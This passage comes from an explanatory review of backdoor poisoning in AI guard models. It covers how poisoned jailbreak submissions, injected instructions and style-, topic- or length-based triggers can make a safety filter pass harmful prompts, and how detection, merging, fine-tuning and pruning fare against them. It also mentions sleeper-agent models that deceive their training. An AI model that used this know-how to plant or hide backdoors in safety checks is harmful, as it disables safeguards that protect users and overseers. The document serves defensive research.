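This can't fully explain the results, because at most three of the safe conversations in the training data mentioned the fictional world. A simple classifier would learn very little from three examples. The researchers call the strength of the effect surprising and suspect that the guard also draws on what its base model learned about the subject before guard training.

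### Checking what comes in

Checking that each submission is a real jailbreak does little to keep out poisoned ones. In *Rapid Poison*, a model classified 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of the ordinary ones.

Looking for prompt injection works better. The researchers had a small Gemini model inspect submissions before proliferation. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones, or 24.1% for the version hardest to spot. At those rates, an attacker would need about 175 submissions to get 18 through, or about 75 with the hardest version. The operator might notice so many similar jailbreaks. Removing the suspicious text from a flagged submission often failed, so discarding the whole submission would be safer.

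An automatic check should add little time to an update. A more serious problem is that it can wrongly reject the only known example of a new jailbreak, leaving the guard vulnerable until a person reviews the decision or another example turns up.

The operator can also generate the variants with a model trained to resist prompt injection. When the researchers used one such model, Meta SecAlign, the share of harmless law questions blocked fell from 98% to zero. This was the best result of any defence they tested, but they tried it on only one target and not on the backdoor. Their injections were fixed and handwritten, and they cite other work in which attackers who adapted to SecAlign got past it.

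Changing the model that writes the variants adds no extra step, but the new model may write worse ones. Peng and colleagues found that about 40% fewer attacks succeeded with their strongest variant-writing model than with their weakest, although attack success did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

*Rapid Poison* also suggests checking the variants themselves, but doesn't test this. Checking should help against over-blocking, where harmless text is labeled "unsafe". A second model could read a few thousand variants quickly, but it might discard cleverly disguised jailbreaks, which the guard most needs to learn.

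They argue that a system like this can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoning at once. Given the SecAlign result, I doubt the conflict is so strict. Most of these checks would take minutes or hours, and deployment at Anthropic could already take days.

### Limiting, testing and undoing updates

*Rapid Poison* didn't test limits on how much any one source can contribute. If each account could supply at most three jailbreaks, the attacker would need six accounts to submit 18. Getting six accounts would be easy where anyone can sign up, but harder in an invitation-only bug bounty programme.

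A per-source limit is hardest to apply when speed matters most, because the first report of a new jailbreak may come from a single source, and waiting for a second could take days. Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, so even a one-day wait would be a serious delay. The operator could instead train on fewer variants of each submission, but the guard would then learn less from it.

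A temporary rule could block new attacks during the wait. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which cut the success of the same jailbreaks more than 15-fold after one example. The rules did worse than a retrained guard on altered versions of the jailbreaks, but a person can read a rule and see what it blocks.

Testing each update on held-out prompts can catch over-blocking if the test is broad enough. Anthropic found its rise in false positives on biology questions this way. But a narrow attack may barely change the average false-positive rate. In one set of *Rapid Poison* experiments, guards that blocked an assistant's name flagged fewer than 1% of general user prompts. A much larger test would help. If a guard started blocking a topic that comes up in one of every 500 prompts, 100,000 test prompts would produce about 200 new false alarms, all on that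 topic. Running the old and new guards on a large sample of past prompts would make that pattern easy to see. This would take more computing power than a small test, and someone would have to read the prompts on which the guards disagreed before the update went out.

Testing a guard on held-out jailbreaks is much less useful for detecting a backdoor. The researchers trained their guards until they classified at least 90% of held-out jailbreaks correctly for every strategy, so the backdoored guards had already passed such a test.

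Another option is to let outsiders write less of the training data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its own browser agent, which it then retrains on the attacks the model finds. When OpenAI sees outsiders use a new technique, it can imitate the technique instead of training on their text. A guard model's developer could do the same. Imitating an attack takes longer than copying it, and the imitation may leave out whatever made the original succeed.

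If a bad update gets through, the operator can go back to the previous guard, which should be quick but reopens every jailbreak the update had closed. An operator who has recorded where each training example came from can instead remove the suspect ones and retrain, which at Anthropic's reported speeds would take two or three hours before deployment. Either way, someone has to notice the problem first. Users will complain if a filter blocks their harmless questions, but nobody is likely to report a backdoor, because only the attackers know about it and they want to keep it.

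## Can anyone tell that a guard model has been backdoored?

A defender who has the model's weights can often find a trigger that is a single odd word, provided the backdoor works well and ordinary words don't also set it off. Triggers based on a style or topic are much harder to find, and no detector has proved reliable enough for a clean result to rule out a backdoor.

There are three places to look, and each requires different access.

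| Where to look | What the defender needs | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples and labels, ideally with a record of who supplied each one | The guard's developer |
| Incoming prompts | Live traffic and, for some methods, the guard's internal activity | The operator |
| Finished model | The weights, or permission to run millions of test prompts | Anyone who downloads an open guard |

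Many operators get their guard model from another company and never see its training data, so the research programme that Reese and colleagues describe focused on finished models and left the search for poisoned data to others.

### The training data

The obvious check is to have a second model or a person relabel every example, then inspect the disagreements. This should expose false labels, but it will also flag many examples that nobody tampered with. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 falsely labelled examples, half the dataset is labelled "safe", and the second labeller catches every planted example but also disputes 5% of the other "safe" labels. In a dataset the size of ShieldGemma's (10,500 examples), half of the disputed labels would be planted. In one the size of Qwen3Guard's (1.19 million), about 30,000 labels would be disputed, and only one in 120 of those would be planted.

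The developer could discard all 30,000 without reading them and lose only 2.5% of the data, but many would be borderline prompts, the kind a guard most needs to learn from.

The second labeller also must not have been trained on the poisoned data. Alibaba corrected Qwen3Guard's labels with models trained on separate halves of the data. If 250 poisoned examples were split evenly, each half would contain about 125. The ToxScreen classifiers were trained on only 70 to 110 poisoned examples, so both of Alibaba's models might learn the backdoor and confirm each other's false labels.

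Outlier filters flag words with a suspiciously strong link to one label. The z-score described earlier can miss a small attack on a large dataset. If half the examples are labelled "safe", a trigger word that appears in 250 of them, all "safe", has a z-score of √250, or about 16. An innocent word that appears in 10,000 examples, 60% of them "safe", scores higher, at 20.

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in text classifiers with as few as 90 poisoned examples. They argue that statistical and data-volume checks are largely ineffective against such small attacks, though they don't report testing any of these checks. Their poisoned examples had false labels, so relabelling might still have caught them.

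Provenance records can make a small attack much easier to find. Suppose one annotator supplied 1,000 labels and falsified 250 of them. A reviewer who read 20 of that annotator's examples would have a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one false label, compared with about 0.4% for 20 random examples from a dataset of 1.19 million. The records help less when the developer downloads a finished dataset from someone else. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside sources fully.

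Relabelling can't detect poisoned examples that are correctly labelled, because the second labeller will agree with every label. Word statistics are also inconclusive, because a trigger may appear only in "safe" examples, but so may an ordinary word like "casserole". The prompt-injection check from *Rapid Poison* wouldn't help either, because harmless prompts with a trigger added contain no injected instructions.

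A developer can still use the training data to narrow a search of the finished model. If 1,000 words are strongly linked to the label "safe", a tester can add each one to known harmful prompts and see whether the guard's verdict changes. A trigger should change the verdict to "safe", unlike an ordinary word such as "casserole". This would work whether or not the labels were correct, but only if the trigger is a word or phrase.

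Hughes and colleagues call training data "easy" to check, so they assume that either a sensible attacker would delete the poisoned examples after training or the auditor would never have access to them. Checking seems harder than they suggest when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. But they are right about access, since an outside auditor would usually have only the model.

### Incoming prompts

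An operator can also try to catch the trigger when someone uses it. Tong and colleagues tested three ways to do this on their quality judge.

ONION looks for words that don't belong. It uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to calculate the text's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. It then deletes one word at a time and repeats the calculation. The suspicion score for word i is

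f_i = p_0 − p_i

where p_0 is the perplexity of the whole text and p_i is the perplexity without that word. If perplexity falls from 300 to 80 when one word goes, the word probably doesn't fit its surroundings. ONION flags any word whose score exceeds a threshold that the defender sets.

Backdoor keyword identification (BKI) instead examines the judge's internal state, which changes with each word the judge reads. A trigger should cause an abrupt change. BKI adds up the changes associated with each word across many texts and treats the words with the highest totals as suspected triggers.

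The third method checks whether the judge's feedback matches its score. The judge writes the feedback first, and a backdoor might change the score but not the feedback. Tong and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to spot mismatches. This check wouldn't work on most guard models, which output only a verdict, but it might work on one that reasons first, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

The table shows how often each method flagged texts with a trigger and, after the slash, how often it flagged texts without one.

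| Trigger | ONION | BKI | Rationale check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93.75% / 82.5% | 0% / 20% | 26.25% / 77.5% |
| Style | 81.25% / 81.25% | 0% / 20% | 66.25% / 77.5% |
| Sentence structure | 78.75% / 81.25% | 52.5% / 20% | 42.5% / 77.5% |

A detector that flagged texts at random would have the same rate on both sides of the slash. ONION did no better than random on the style trigger and only slightly better on the rare word. The rationale check did worse than random on every trigger. BKI never caught the rare word, although it was designed to find a single repeated word, but it flagged the sentence-structure trigger more than twice as often as clean text, the best result in the table.

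ONION might do better on a guard model that reads short prompts. Tong and colleagues' judge reads whole answers, and ONION flags an answer if it finds even one unusual word. If each non-trigger word had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, ONION would raise a false alarm on 83% of 175-word answers but only 18% of 20-word prompts. A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. Tong and colleagues report only one result per trigger, so their results don't show the effect of changing the threshold.

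Even a much better detector would struggle because triggered prompts are so rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger and ONION performs as it did on the rare word. Among a million prompts:

- 100 contain the trigger, and ONION flags about 94 of them
- 999,900 don't, and ONION flags about 824,900 of them

So only about one alarm in 8,800 is real. Picking prompts at random would find one triggered prompt in every 10,000, so checking the flagged prompts is barely better than checking at random. With BKI's rates for sentence structure, about one alarm in 3,800 would be real. For one alarm in 12 to be real, a detector that caught as many triggers as ONION would need a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

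### Signs inside the guard

Some newer methods analyze a model's internal activity as it processes each prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, which break that activity down into many separate features. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, a few features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The triggers were fixed sequences that made the models switch language. The researchers knew these sequences and used triggered prompts to find the features, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have such prompts.

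Without them, the defender might look for prompts that the guard labels safe but represents internally as harmful. That may fail too, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt makes the model's internal activity resemble its activity on harmless prompts. *Rapid Poison* found a similar effect in the later layers of a poisoned Llama Guard 4.

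Confidence is another possible sign of a backdoor. *ConfGuard* (2025) reports that backdoored chat models produce the attacker's chosen text with unusually high and steady confidence. But a guard often outputs a single word, and it is normally very confident when it calls a harmless prompt safe. If it is just as confident when it calls a triggered harmful prompt safe, as in the toy classifier, a defender can't use confidence to distinguish the two.

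An older method called STRIP mixes the input with random clean text several times and treats an answer that stays the same as a sign of a backdoor. On a guard, this would flag harmless prompts, because they remain safe when mixed with clean text. A defender could mix in known harmful text instead. The guard should then label the mixture "unsafe", but might still label it "safe" if the prompt contains a strong trigger. This variation would need testing, since a long harmless prompt could also keep the guard from detecting the harmful text.

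### Searching the finished model

Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to examine a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare them with, but the signs of a backdoor get lost in large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to an input that causes it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

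Trigger inversion is in one respect easier on a guard model than on a chat model. Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender must know what the attacker wants, because models have many harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. An attacker might want almost anything from a chat model, but the main worry with a guard is that harmful prompts pass as "safe", so the defender can test for that directly.

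The simplest way to search for a backdoor is to try many possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues ran the token search described earlier on 28 combinations of model and backdoor, using about 24,000 tokens and 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 combinations and was among the top three in 17.

These figures cover every kind of backdoor in ToxScreen, not just those in classifiers. They also include the Qwen3-4B classifier, where first place means little because almost any token worked.

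The test was also easier than a real search because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A defender who sampled 24,000 tokens from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 would have only a 19% chance of including a given single-token trigger. Searching the whole vocabulary would ensure the trigger was included, but would take about five times as much computation.

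For single tokens, the cost is modest:

24,000 tokens × 150 prompts = 3.6 million classifications

At 1,000 classifications a second, this takes an hour. A trigger made of two tokens is another matter, because the defender has to try every ordered pair:

24,000 × 24,000 = 576 million candidates

576 million × 150 prompts = 86.4 billion classifications

The same computer would need 1,000 days. A tester could cut that to about 33 days by trying each pair on five prompts and dropping those that never worked. But three tokens give 13.8 trillion candidates, and testing each on five prompts would take more than 2,000 years.

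However, a longer trigger may not need an exact match. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger often activates a backdoor, and that in some models a single token from it is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. If one token of a long trigger activates a guard's backdoor, a search of single tokens could find the trigger. But Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor that similar phrases rarely set off, so a defender can't count on inexact matches.

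### Following the gradients

A defender can search for a trigger using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, instead of trying every candidate. Hughes and colleagues tried three such searches, which found general-purpose jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers.

This is weak evidence about guard models. The basic search was for text that would make the model begin its answer with a compliant phrase, which a classifier never produces. A more elaborate version targeted refusal, sentiment and hostility towards a named person. Neither was a search for text that would make a model output "safe". Such a search might find text that fools the guard but isn't the trigger, though even that would show the developer a weakness to fix.

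Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to tell triggers from jailbreaks. They start with a score B, which measures how strongly the model's internal state points in the direction associated with refusing. B depends on the weights θ and the input x. They then calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

which describes how a small change to the input alters each weight's influence on the score. This is a measure of curvature, and σ₁ is the largest effect that any one direction of change can have. When the model refuses normally, σ₁ is large. The researchers' hypothesis was that a jailbreak only lowers the refusal score, whereas a trigger makes the model bypass the weights that carry out refusal, so σ₁ drops. For each candidate c, they compare

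ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

A low ratio suggests a planted trigger. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Hughes and colleagues report in their blog post that combining curvature with the refusal score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while the gradient searches never recovered it.

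There is no clear evidence that the measure works on misclassification backdoors. The paper defines B for refusal, sentiment and attitudes towards a named person, but not for safe and unsafe verdicts. The 42% comes from refusal and sentiment backdoors, and the paper's chart of ratios averages across attack types. A guard's developer could define B as the gap between the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe", but would have to test whether triggers reduce σ₁ in the same way.

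In ToxScreen, poisoning also shifted some models' scores by up to 10 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The researchers report this warning sign for the same three objectives, but again not for misclassification. Detecting the shift also requires a clean model with the same training, which someone who has downloaded a guard won't normally have.

### Making the model repeat its training data

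*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes a scanner for finding backdoor triggers in language models. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples most strongly. The scanner prompts a model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation, then searches the output for suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers.

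The scanner ranks fragments by three signs: the model attends to the fragment almost independently of the rest of the prompt, the model's output becomes much more predictable, and partial versions of the fragment also trigger the backdoor. It needs the model's weights but no clean model, training data or knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and raised few false alarms, though its announcement doesn't give the rates.

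Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, which should suit a backdoor that always produces "safe". But a guard's verdict is usually predictable even without a trigger, so the second sign may not help. If the developer trained the guard to predict only the verdict, and not the words of the prompt, the guard may also have memorised less of the prompts that contained the trigger, and so have less to leak.

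Hughes and colleagues object that the method assumes every poisoned prompt starts with the same fixed phrase, and doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are spread through the text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) adds some evidence about triggers without a fixed phrase. The researchers sampled 512 short texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional world. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have activated it. They tested only the sampling of memorised text, not Microsoft's full scanner, so their result doesn't show how often the scanner would fail.

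### Triggers that no token carries

A token search works only if adding the right token to a prompt activates the backdoor. With a style trigger, there may be no such token, because one archaic word doesn't make a whole request read like scripture. The tester can instead rewrite the harmful prompts in different styles. Trying 100 styles on 150 prompts takes only 15,000 classifications, but it can find only trigger styles that the tester thought to include. Rewriting may also make some prompts less clearly harmful, so the tester would need to compare the results with those of another guard.

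A backdoor triggered by a topic is also hard to find with a token search, because adding a company's name to the end of an unrelated request doesn't make the request about that company. Hughes and colleagues say that a token search wouldn't find their backdoor against a named person, and neither would anyone who doesn't already suspect that person is the target. But related names can also set off a backdoor, as they did with the politician trigger in ToxScreen, so a search that finds several of them could lead the tester to the topic.

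In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning by working backwards from the backdoored behaviour. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then for known features that resembled those changes. The method worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

A trigger can be independent of what the text says. Wen and colleagues trained classifiers to give the attacker's chosen label whenever an input reached a certain length, fell within a range of lengths or had an exact number of tokens. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time on four models, none of which was a guard model. It works because language models represent each token's position in the text, so length affects their internal activity. A token search would miss this trigger unless the added token happened to bring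 a prompt to the right length.

The usual detectors also did badly. ONION reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its most aggressive setting, and only because deleting words made some inputs too short to activate the backdoor. STRIP's results also happened to depend on input length. It added about 60 tokens of text to each input, and the backdoor activated at 90 tokens. Inputs of 65 to 70 tokens always exceeded 90 with the added text, which made the backdoor obvious. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the backdoored model looked almost the same as a clean one.

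But length is easy to test once someone thinks of it. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model similar inputs of different lengths and looking for abrupt changes. For a guard, a tester could write 20 harmful prompts at every length from 1 to 1,000 tokens, leaving out lengths too short to express a harmful request. That takes at most 20,000 classifications, far fewer than a token search would need. A backdoor that passed every harmful prompt above a certain length might show up in an ordinary test if the test included enough long harmful prompts and the developer sorted the errors by length.

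Wen and colleagues also made a backdoor that needed both a certain word and a certain prompt length. A token search on short prompts would miss this trigger, and so would a test of lengths without the word. Testing every combination of 24,000 tokens, 150 prompts and 100 ranges of length is still possible, and would take 360 million classifications, or about 100 hours at the speed assumed earlier. But the tester would first have to suspect that a word and a length were combined, and there are many other possible combinations, such as a word that triggers the backdoor only in a particular style or on a particular topic.

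## Can a backdoor be removed once it is there?

Researchers have removed backdoors from several language models, in some cases almost completely, but Tong and colleagues didn't try to repair their poisoned Llama Guard model. They got their best result on a judge model that scores answers, where averaging its weights with another judge's cut attack success from 93.8% to 0%. The same repair cut it only from 95% to 58.8% on a judge that picks the better of two answers. Retraining on verified data should be more dependable, but it only works if the developer has such data.

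### Averaging two models

Model merging combines two models by averaging their weights, one by one. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, the merged model has

θ_merged = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B

where α is the share given to the first model. Tong and colleagues used α = 0.5, a plain average. Merging needs no training data and hardly any computing power, and developers of judges already use it to combine skills.

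Both models must have the same architecture and come from the same base model. If θ_0 is the base model's weights, the formula becomes

θ_merged = θ_0 + α (θ_A − θ_0) + (1 − α) (θ_B − θ_0)

Each bracket is the change that fine-tuning made to one model. If only model A has a backdoor, merging shrinks the changes that produce it to a fraction α of their original size. Merging weakens ordinary skills less because both models learned them.

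In the toy classifier described earlier, the trigger's weight was −8 in the poisoned model and 0 in the clean one. Merging the two models gives the trigger a weight of −8α, so a typical harmful prompt with the trigger has a logit of 4 − 8α. At α = 0.5 the logit is zero, which means a 50% probability of "unsafe". At α = 0.3 it is 1.6, which means an 83% probability. The same prompt without the trigger has a logit of 4 for any α.

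Merging can't dilute a backdoor that was already in the base model, because the base weights θ_0 keep their full strength. It also doesn't help if both models learned the same backdoor, since a trigger with a weight of −8 in each model still has a weight of −8 in the average. Two guards trained on the same poisoned public dataset could easily learn the same backdoor.

The need for a common base model also rules out most pairs of guards. Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard can't be merged, for example. Meta's Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard could be, because both have versions built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But they may have learned different categories of harm and different answer formats, and an average of the two might do neither job well.

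### Results on the poisoned judges

Tong and colleagues compared merging with two other repairs. They fine-tuned the judge further on clean data, or they put five worked examples in its prompt, each with a reasoned verdict, hoping it would imitate the reasoning. The table shows the results for the scoring judge when the attacker had full control of the poisoned data and the trigger was a rare word.

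| Scoring judge | Top score for the attacker | Attacker's average score (out of 5) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0% | 1.51 | 42.5% |
| Poisoned, no repair | 93.8% | 4.90 | 45.0% |
| Worked examples | 75.0% | 4.65 | 25.0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 6.25% | 2.79 | 35.0% |
| Merging | 0% | 1.62 | 53.8% |

Adding worked examples to the prompt leaves the backdoor in place because the model's weights don't change. The examples have to outweigh the backdoor's influence, and they mostly failed to do so.

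After merging, the attacker's average score fell almost to its level before poisoning, but after clean fine-tuning it was still more than a point above that level. The trigger was therefore still raising scores after clean fine-tuning, though seldom to the maximum. Counting only top scores makes clean fine-tuning look nearly as good as merging, with a difference of five answers on 80 test prompts.

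The dilution argument for merging assumes that one of the two models is clean, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that both of theirs were poisoned. They merged a judge that scores answers with one that compares them. The two backdoors may have differed enough to dilute each other, since one pushed towards a top score and the other towards choosing a particular answer. Merging might not work for two poisoned guards, because both would have learned to answer "safe".

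Results were much worse for the judge that compares answers. These rates show how often it preferred the attacker's answer, again with a rare word as the trigger.

| What the attacker controlled | Before poisoning | After poisoning | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 18.8% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Inputs and labels | 27.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Inputs, labels and choice of examples | 22.5% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

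Merging undid only about half of the increase from the strongest attack. With the weakest attack, the attacker won 37 of 80 comparisons after merging, up from 25 before. That difference could be partly chance, but it isn't evidence that merging helped.

Tong and colleagues present merging as a way to get one model that can both score and compare. If they tested the same merged model on both tasks, the backdoor disappeared on one task but remained on the other. Anyone repairing a guard that screens both prompts and answers should therefore test it on both.

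Worked examples were even more misleading for the comparing judge. They raised its clean accuracy from 53.8% to 85.0%, higher than before the poisoning, but the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. An operator who judged the repair by clean accuracy would have thought it had worked.

All these repair results are for a backdoor triggered by a rare word. Tong and colleagues don't report whether merging removes a backdoor triggered by style or sentence structure.

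### Attacks that survive merging

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) made the dilution argument in *BadMerging*, a study of merging as a target for attackers. When they merged an image classifier containing an ordinary backdoor with clean ones, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time because merging had scaled down the poisoned model's changes. One common merging method, for instance, multiplies each model's changes by 0.3.

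Researchers designed a backdoor that works whether the poisoned model makes up a large or small share of the merged model. It succeeded more than 90% of the time after merging, even though the attacker supplied only one of the models and didn't need to know which others would be used. All the existing defences they tried failed.

This undermines merging as a general defence, since an attacker who expects it can prepare for it. However, the attack changes how the model is trained as well as what it is trained on, so it is open to someone who publishes a finished guard model but not to a dishonest annotator, who controls only examples and labels. It is also unclear how well the method would work on text, where an attacker can't adjust a trigger in tiny steps as they can with the pixels of an image.

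Merging can also introduce a backdoor, because the second guard that an operator downloads to dilute a suspected backdoor in the first may contain one too. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a model with excellent test results and waits for someone to merge it.

### Further training on clean data

Adding more clean examples wouldn't remove the backdoor from the toy classifier, because examples without the trigger don't change the trigger's weight. In a real network, further training can erode a backdoor by accident, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much the model forgets depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

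In the best-known demonstration of persistence, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive language models whose backdoors survived safety training. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the backdoors lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even when the researchers trained the models to behave the same way without writing out that reasoning. The backdoor that Qi and colleagues planted in an older toxicity detector also survived fine-tuning on clean data, and a guard that outputs one word may be more like that detector than like the models in *Sleeper Agents*.

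In a newer case, Wen and colleagues planted length triggers, and the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026). Help Net Security doesn't name the test behind that figure. If it was the main test, in which the model sorts news articles into four topics, the surviving backdoor accounts for only about 15 of the 40 percentage points, because even a clean model gives the attacker's chosen label about 25% of the time. Help Net Security rightly warns companies not to assume that fine-tuning on their own data will clean a compromised model.

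Fine-tuning on relevant data can work much better. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* tested several ways of repairing chat models whose backdoors made them answer harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over four kinds of attack. Safety fine-tuning is further training on examples of safe behaviour. The last two columns show methods described below.

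| Chat model | No repair | Safety fine-tuning | Ordinary pruning | Critical-neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 20.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 25.6% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 32.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 0.01% |

Safety fine-tuning almost eliminated the backdoors in the Gemma and Qwen models, but the two Llama models still answered more than half of the triggered requests. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Several guards are built on Llama models, so their developers can't assume that results from another model family will apply.

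A developer who knows the trigger can counter the backdoor more directly by adding the trigger to harmful prompts, labeling them "unsafe" and training on them. In the toy classifier, such an example pushes the trigger's weight back up as strongly as a poisoned example first pushed it down.

A few contradictory examples may not be enough, though. Wen and colleagues mixed 100 correctly labelled examples that met the trigger condition into the poisoned training data. Attack success fell to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but the attack still worked 95% of the time when the trigger was any length above a threshold. The examples were part of the original training rather than a later repair, but the result suggests that a broad trigger is harder to correct than a narrow one.

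### Cutting out the backdoor

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, or removes whole components. Pruning would be an ideal repair if a backdoor occupied a small part of the network and general ability was spread across the rest. Hughes and colleagues tested five pruning methods on their backdoored models, removing 10%, 50% or 90% of the chosen components or weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which a model that guesses would score about 25%.

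For backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads cut average attack success from about 21% to 10%. Removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to between 43% and 45%. Hughes and colleagues describe that as keeping about 75% of the original score, but guessing alone would score 25%, and the models kept little more than half of their advantage over that. Pruning individual weights throughout the model cut attack success to 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to about 30%, close to guessing.

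For backdoors that make a model's answers hostile in tone, removing half of the components cut attack success from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. When 90% were removed, attack success rose to between 61% and 81%, and MMLU accuracy fell to the level of guessing. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor got stronger, because a badly damaged model may produce text that the scoring model classifies as negative.

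The same problem can make a repair look more effective than it is. A chat model that produces gibberish can't comply with a harmful request, so breaking it lowers the attack success rate. A broken guard might label everything "safe", which would make its backdoor look much worse, or everything "unsafe", which would make the backdoor look completely cured. Hughes and colleagues report no pruning results for the classifiers in their collection, so their experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

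Critical-neuron pruning is more selective. The method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* first searches for a string of tokens that makes the model treat harmful prompts as harmless. It then compares each neuron's average activity on harmful prompts containing that string (A_trig) with its average on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts (A_normal). For neurons with positive activity, the method selects those where

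A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

The settings for Llama-2-7B are η = 1 and λ = 0.25. A neuron whose activity rises from 2 to 4 passes both tests. One that rises from 10 to 11.5 passes only the first, because a 15% increase is too small for the second. In some layers, the method also selects neurons whose activity changes sign, if the change is large enough. It then nearly switches off the selected neurons by multiplying their weights by a small number.

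The damping affected only about 0.1% of neurons. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 65.18% to 2.90%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The rate also fell for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, from 56.5% to 7.3%. Too much damping made the models far less useful, but the paper gives two different values for the multiplier it used, 0.01 in a table of settings and 0.1 in the text.

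The search usually produced garbled strings unrelated to the planted triggers, but the repair also worked against the original triggers. A defender may therefore be able to disable a backdoor without learning its real trigger. This is encouraging for guards, because a triggered harmful prompt also comes to resemble a harmless one inside the model. But the researchers tested only chat models, with fixed words or phrases as triggers. If a guard's trigger is a style or topic, there may be no short string that activates the right neurons.

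### What a repair can damage

Fine-tuning a guard can damage its ability to detect harmful content, even when the data contains nothing malicious. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) imitated a company adapting a guard to its own field by fine-tuning three guard models on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

WildGuard became clearly worse. With Llama Guard 3 as the judge, the attack success rate across four collections of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The increase was larger for malware and hacking, from 10% to 40%, but those percentages probably represent about ten prompts.

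The largest drop was in IBM's Granite Guardian, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after fine-tuning. This figure calls for caution because Hossain and colleagues counted refusals by looking for keywords in the responses to 20 harmful prompts, while a guard model is built to give a verdict and may never write a refusal. The measure evidently doesn't suit Llama Guard 3, which was counted as refusing only 5% of the prompts before any fine-tuning and giving "ambiguous" responses to 90%. Its refusal rate rose to 15% after fine-tuning.

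Granite Guardian's internal activity gives better evidence of damage. Before fine-tuning, it differed clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, and afterwards the difference was almost zero. Hossain and colleagues argue that specialised guards are fragile because they represent the distinction in only a few directions of activity. But Granite Guardian lost nearly all of the difference in fewer than 200 training steps, and the other two guards lost much less, so something may also have gone wrong in that particular run.

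Alpaca is also a poor choice for repairing a guard, because it trains a model to follow instructions rather than label them. Training on prompts with correct safety labels should do less harm. The length-trigger experiment and the WildGuard result both suggest avoiding unrelated data, which may leave part of the backdoor in place and make the guard worse at everything else.

Hossain and colleagues also tested a way to limit the damage. They added a penalty to the training loss that grows as the model's internal activity moves away from the original model's along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. With the penalty, WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before any fine-tuning, and Granite Guardian's refusal rate recovered to 75%.

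If the guard has a backdoor, though, the "original" is the poisoned model. The penalty uses prompts without the trigger, so it might protect the guard's normal judgement while letting the backdoor fade, or it might hold in place weights that the backdoor depends on. Hossain and colleagues leave the effect of deliberately malicious data to later work.

### Starting again from verified data

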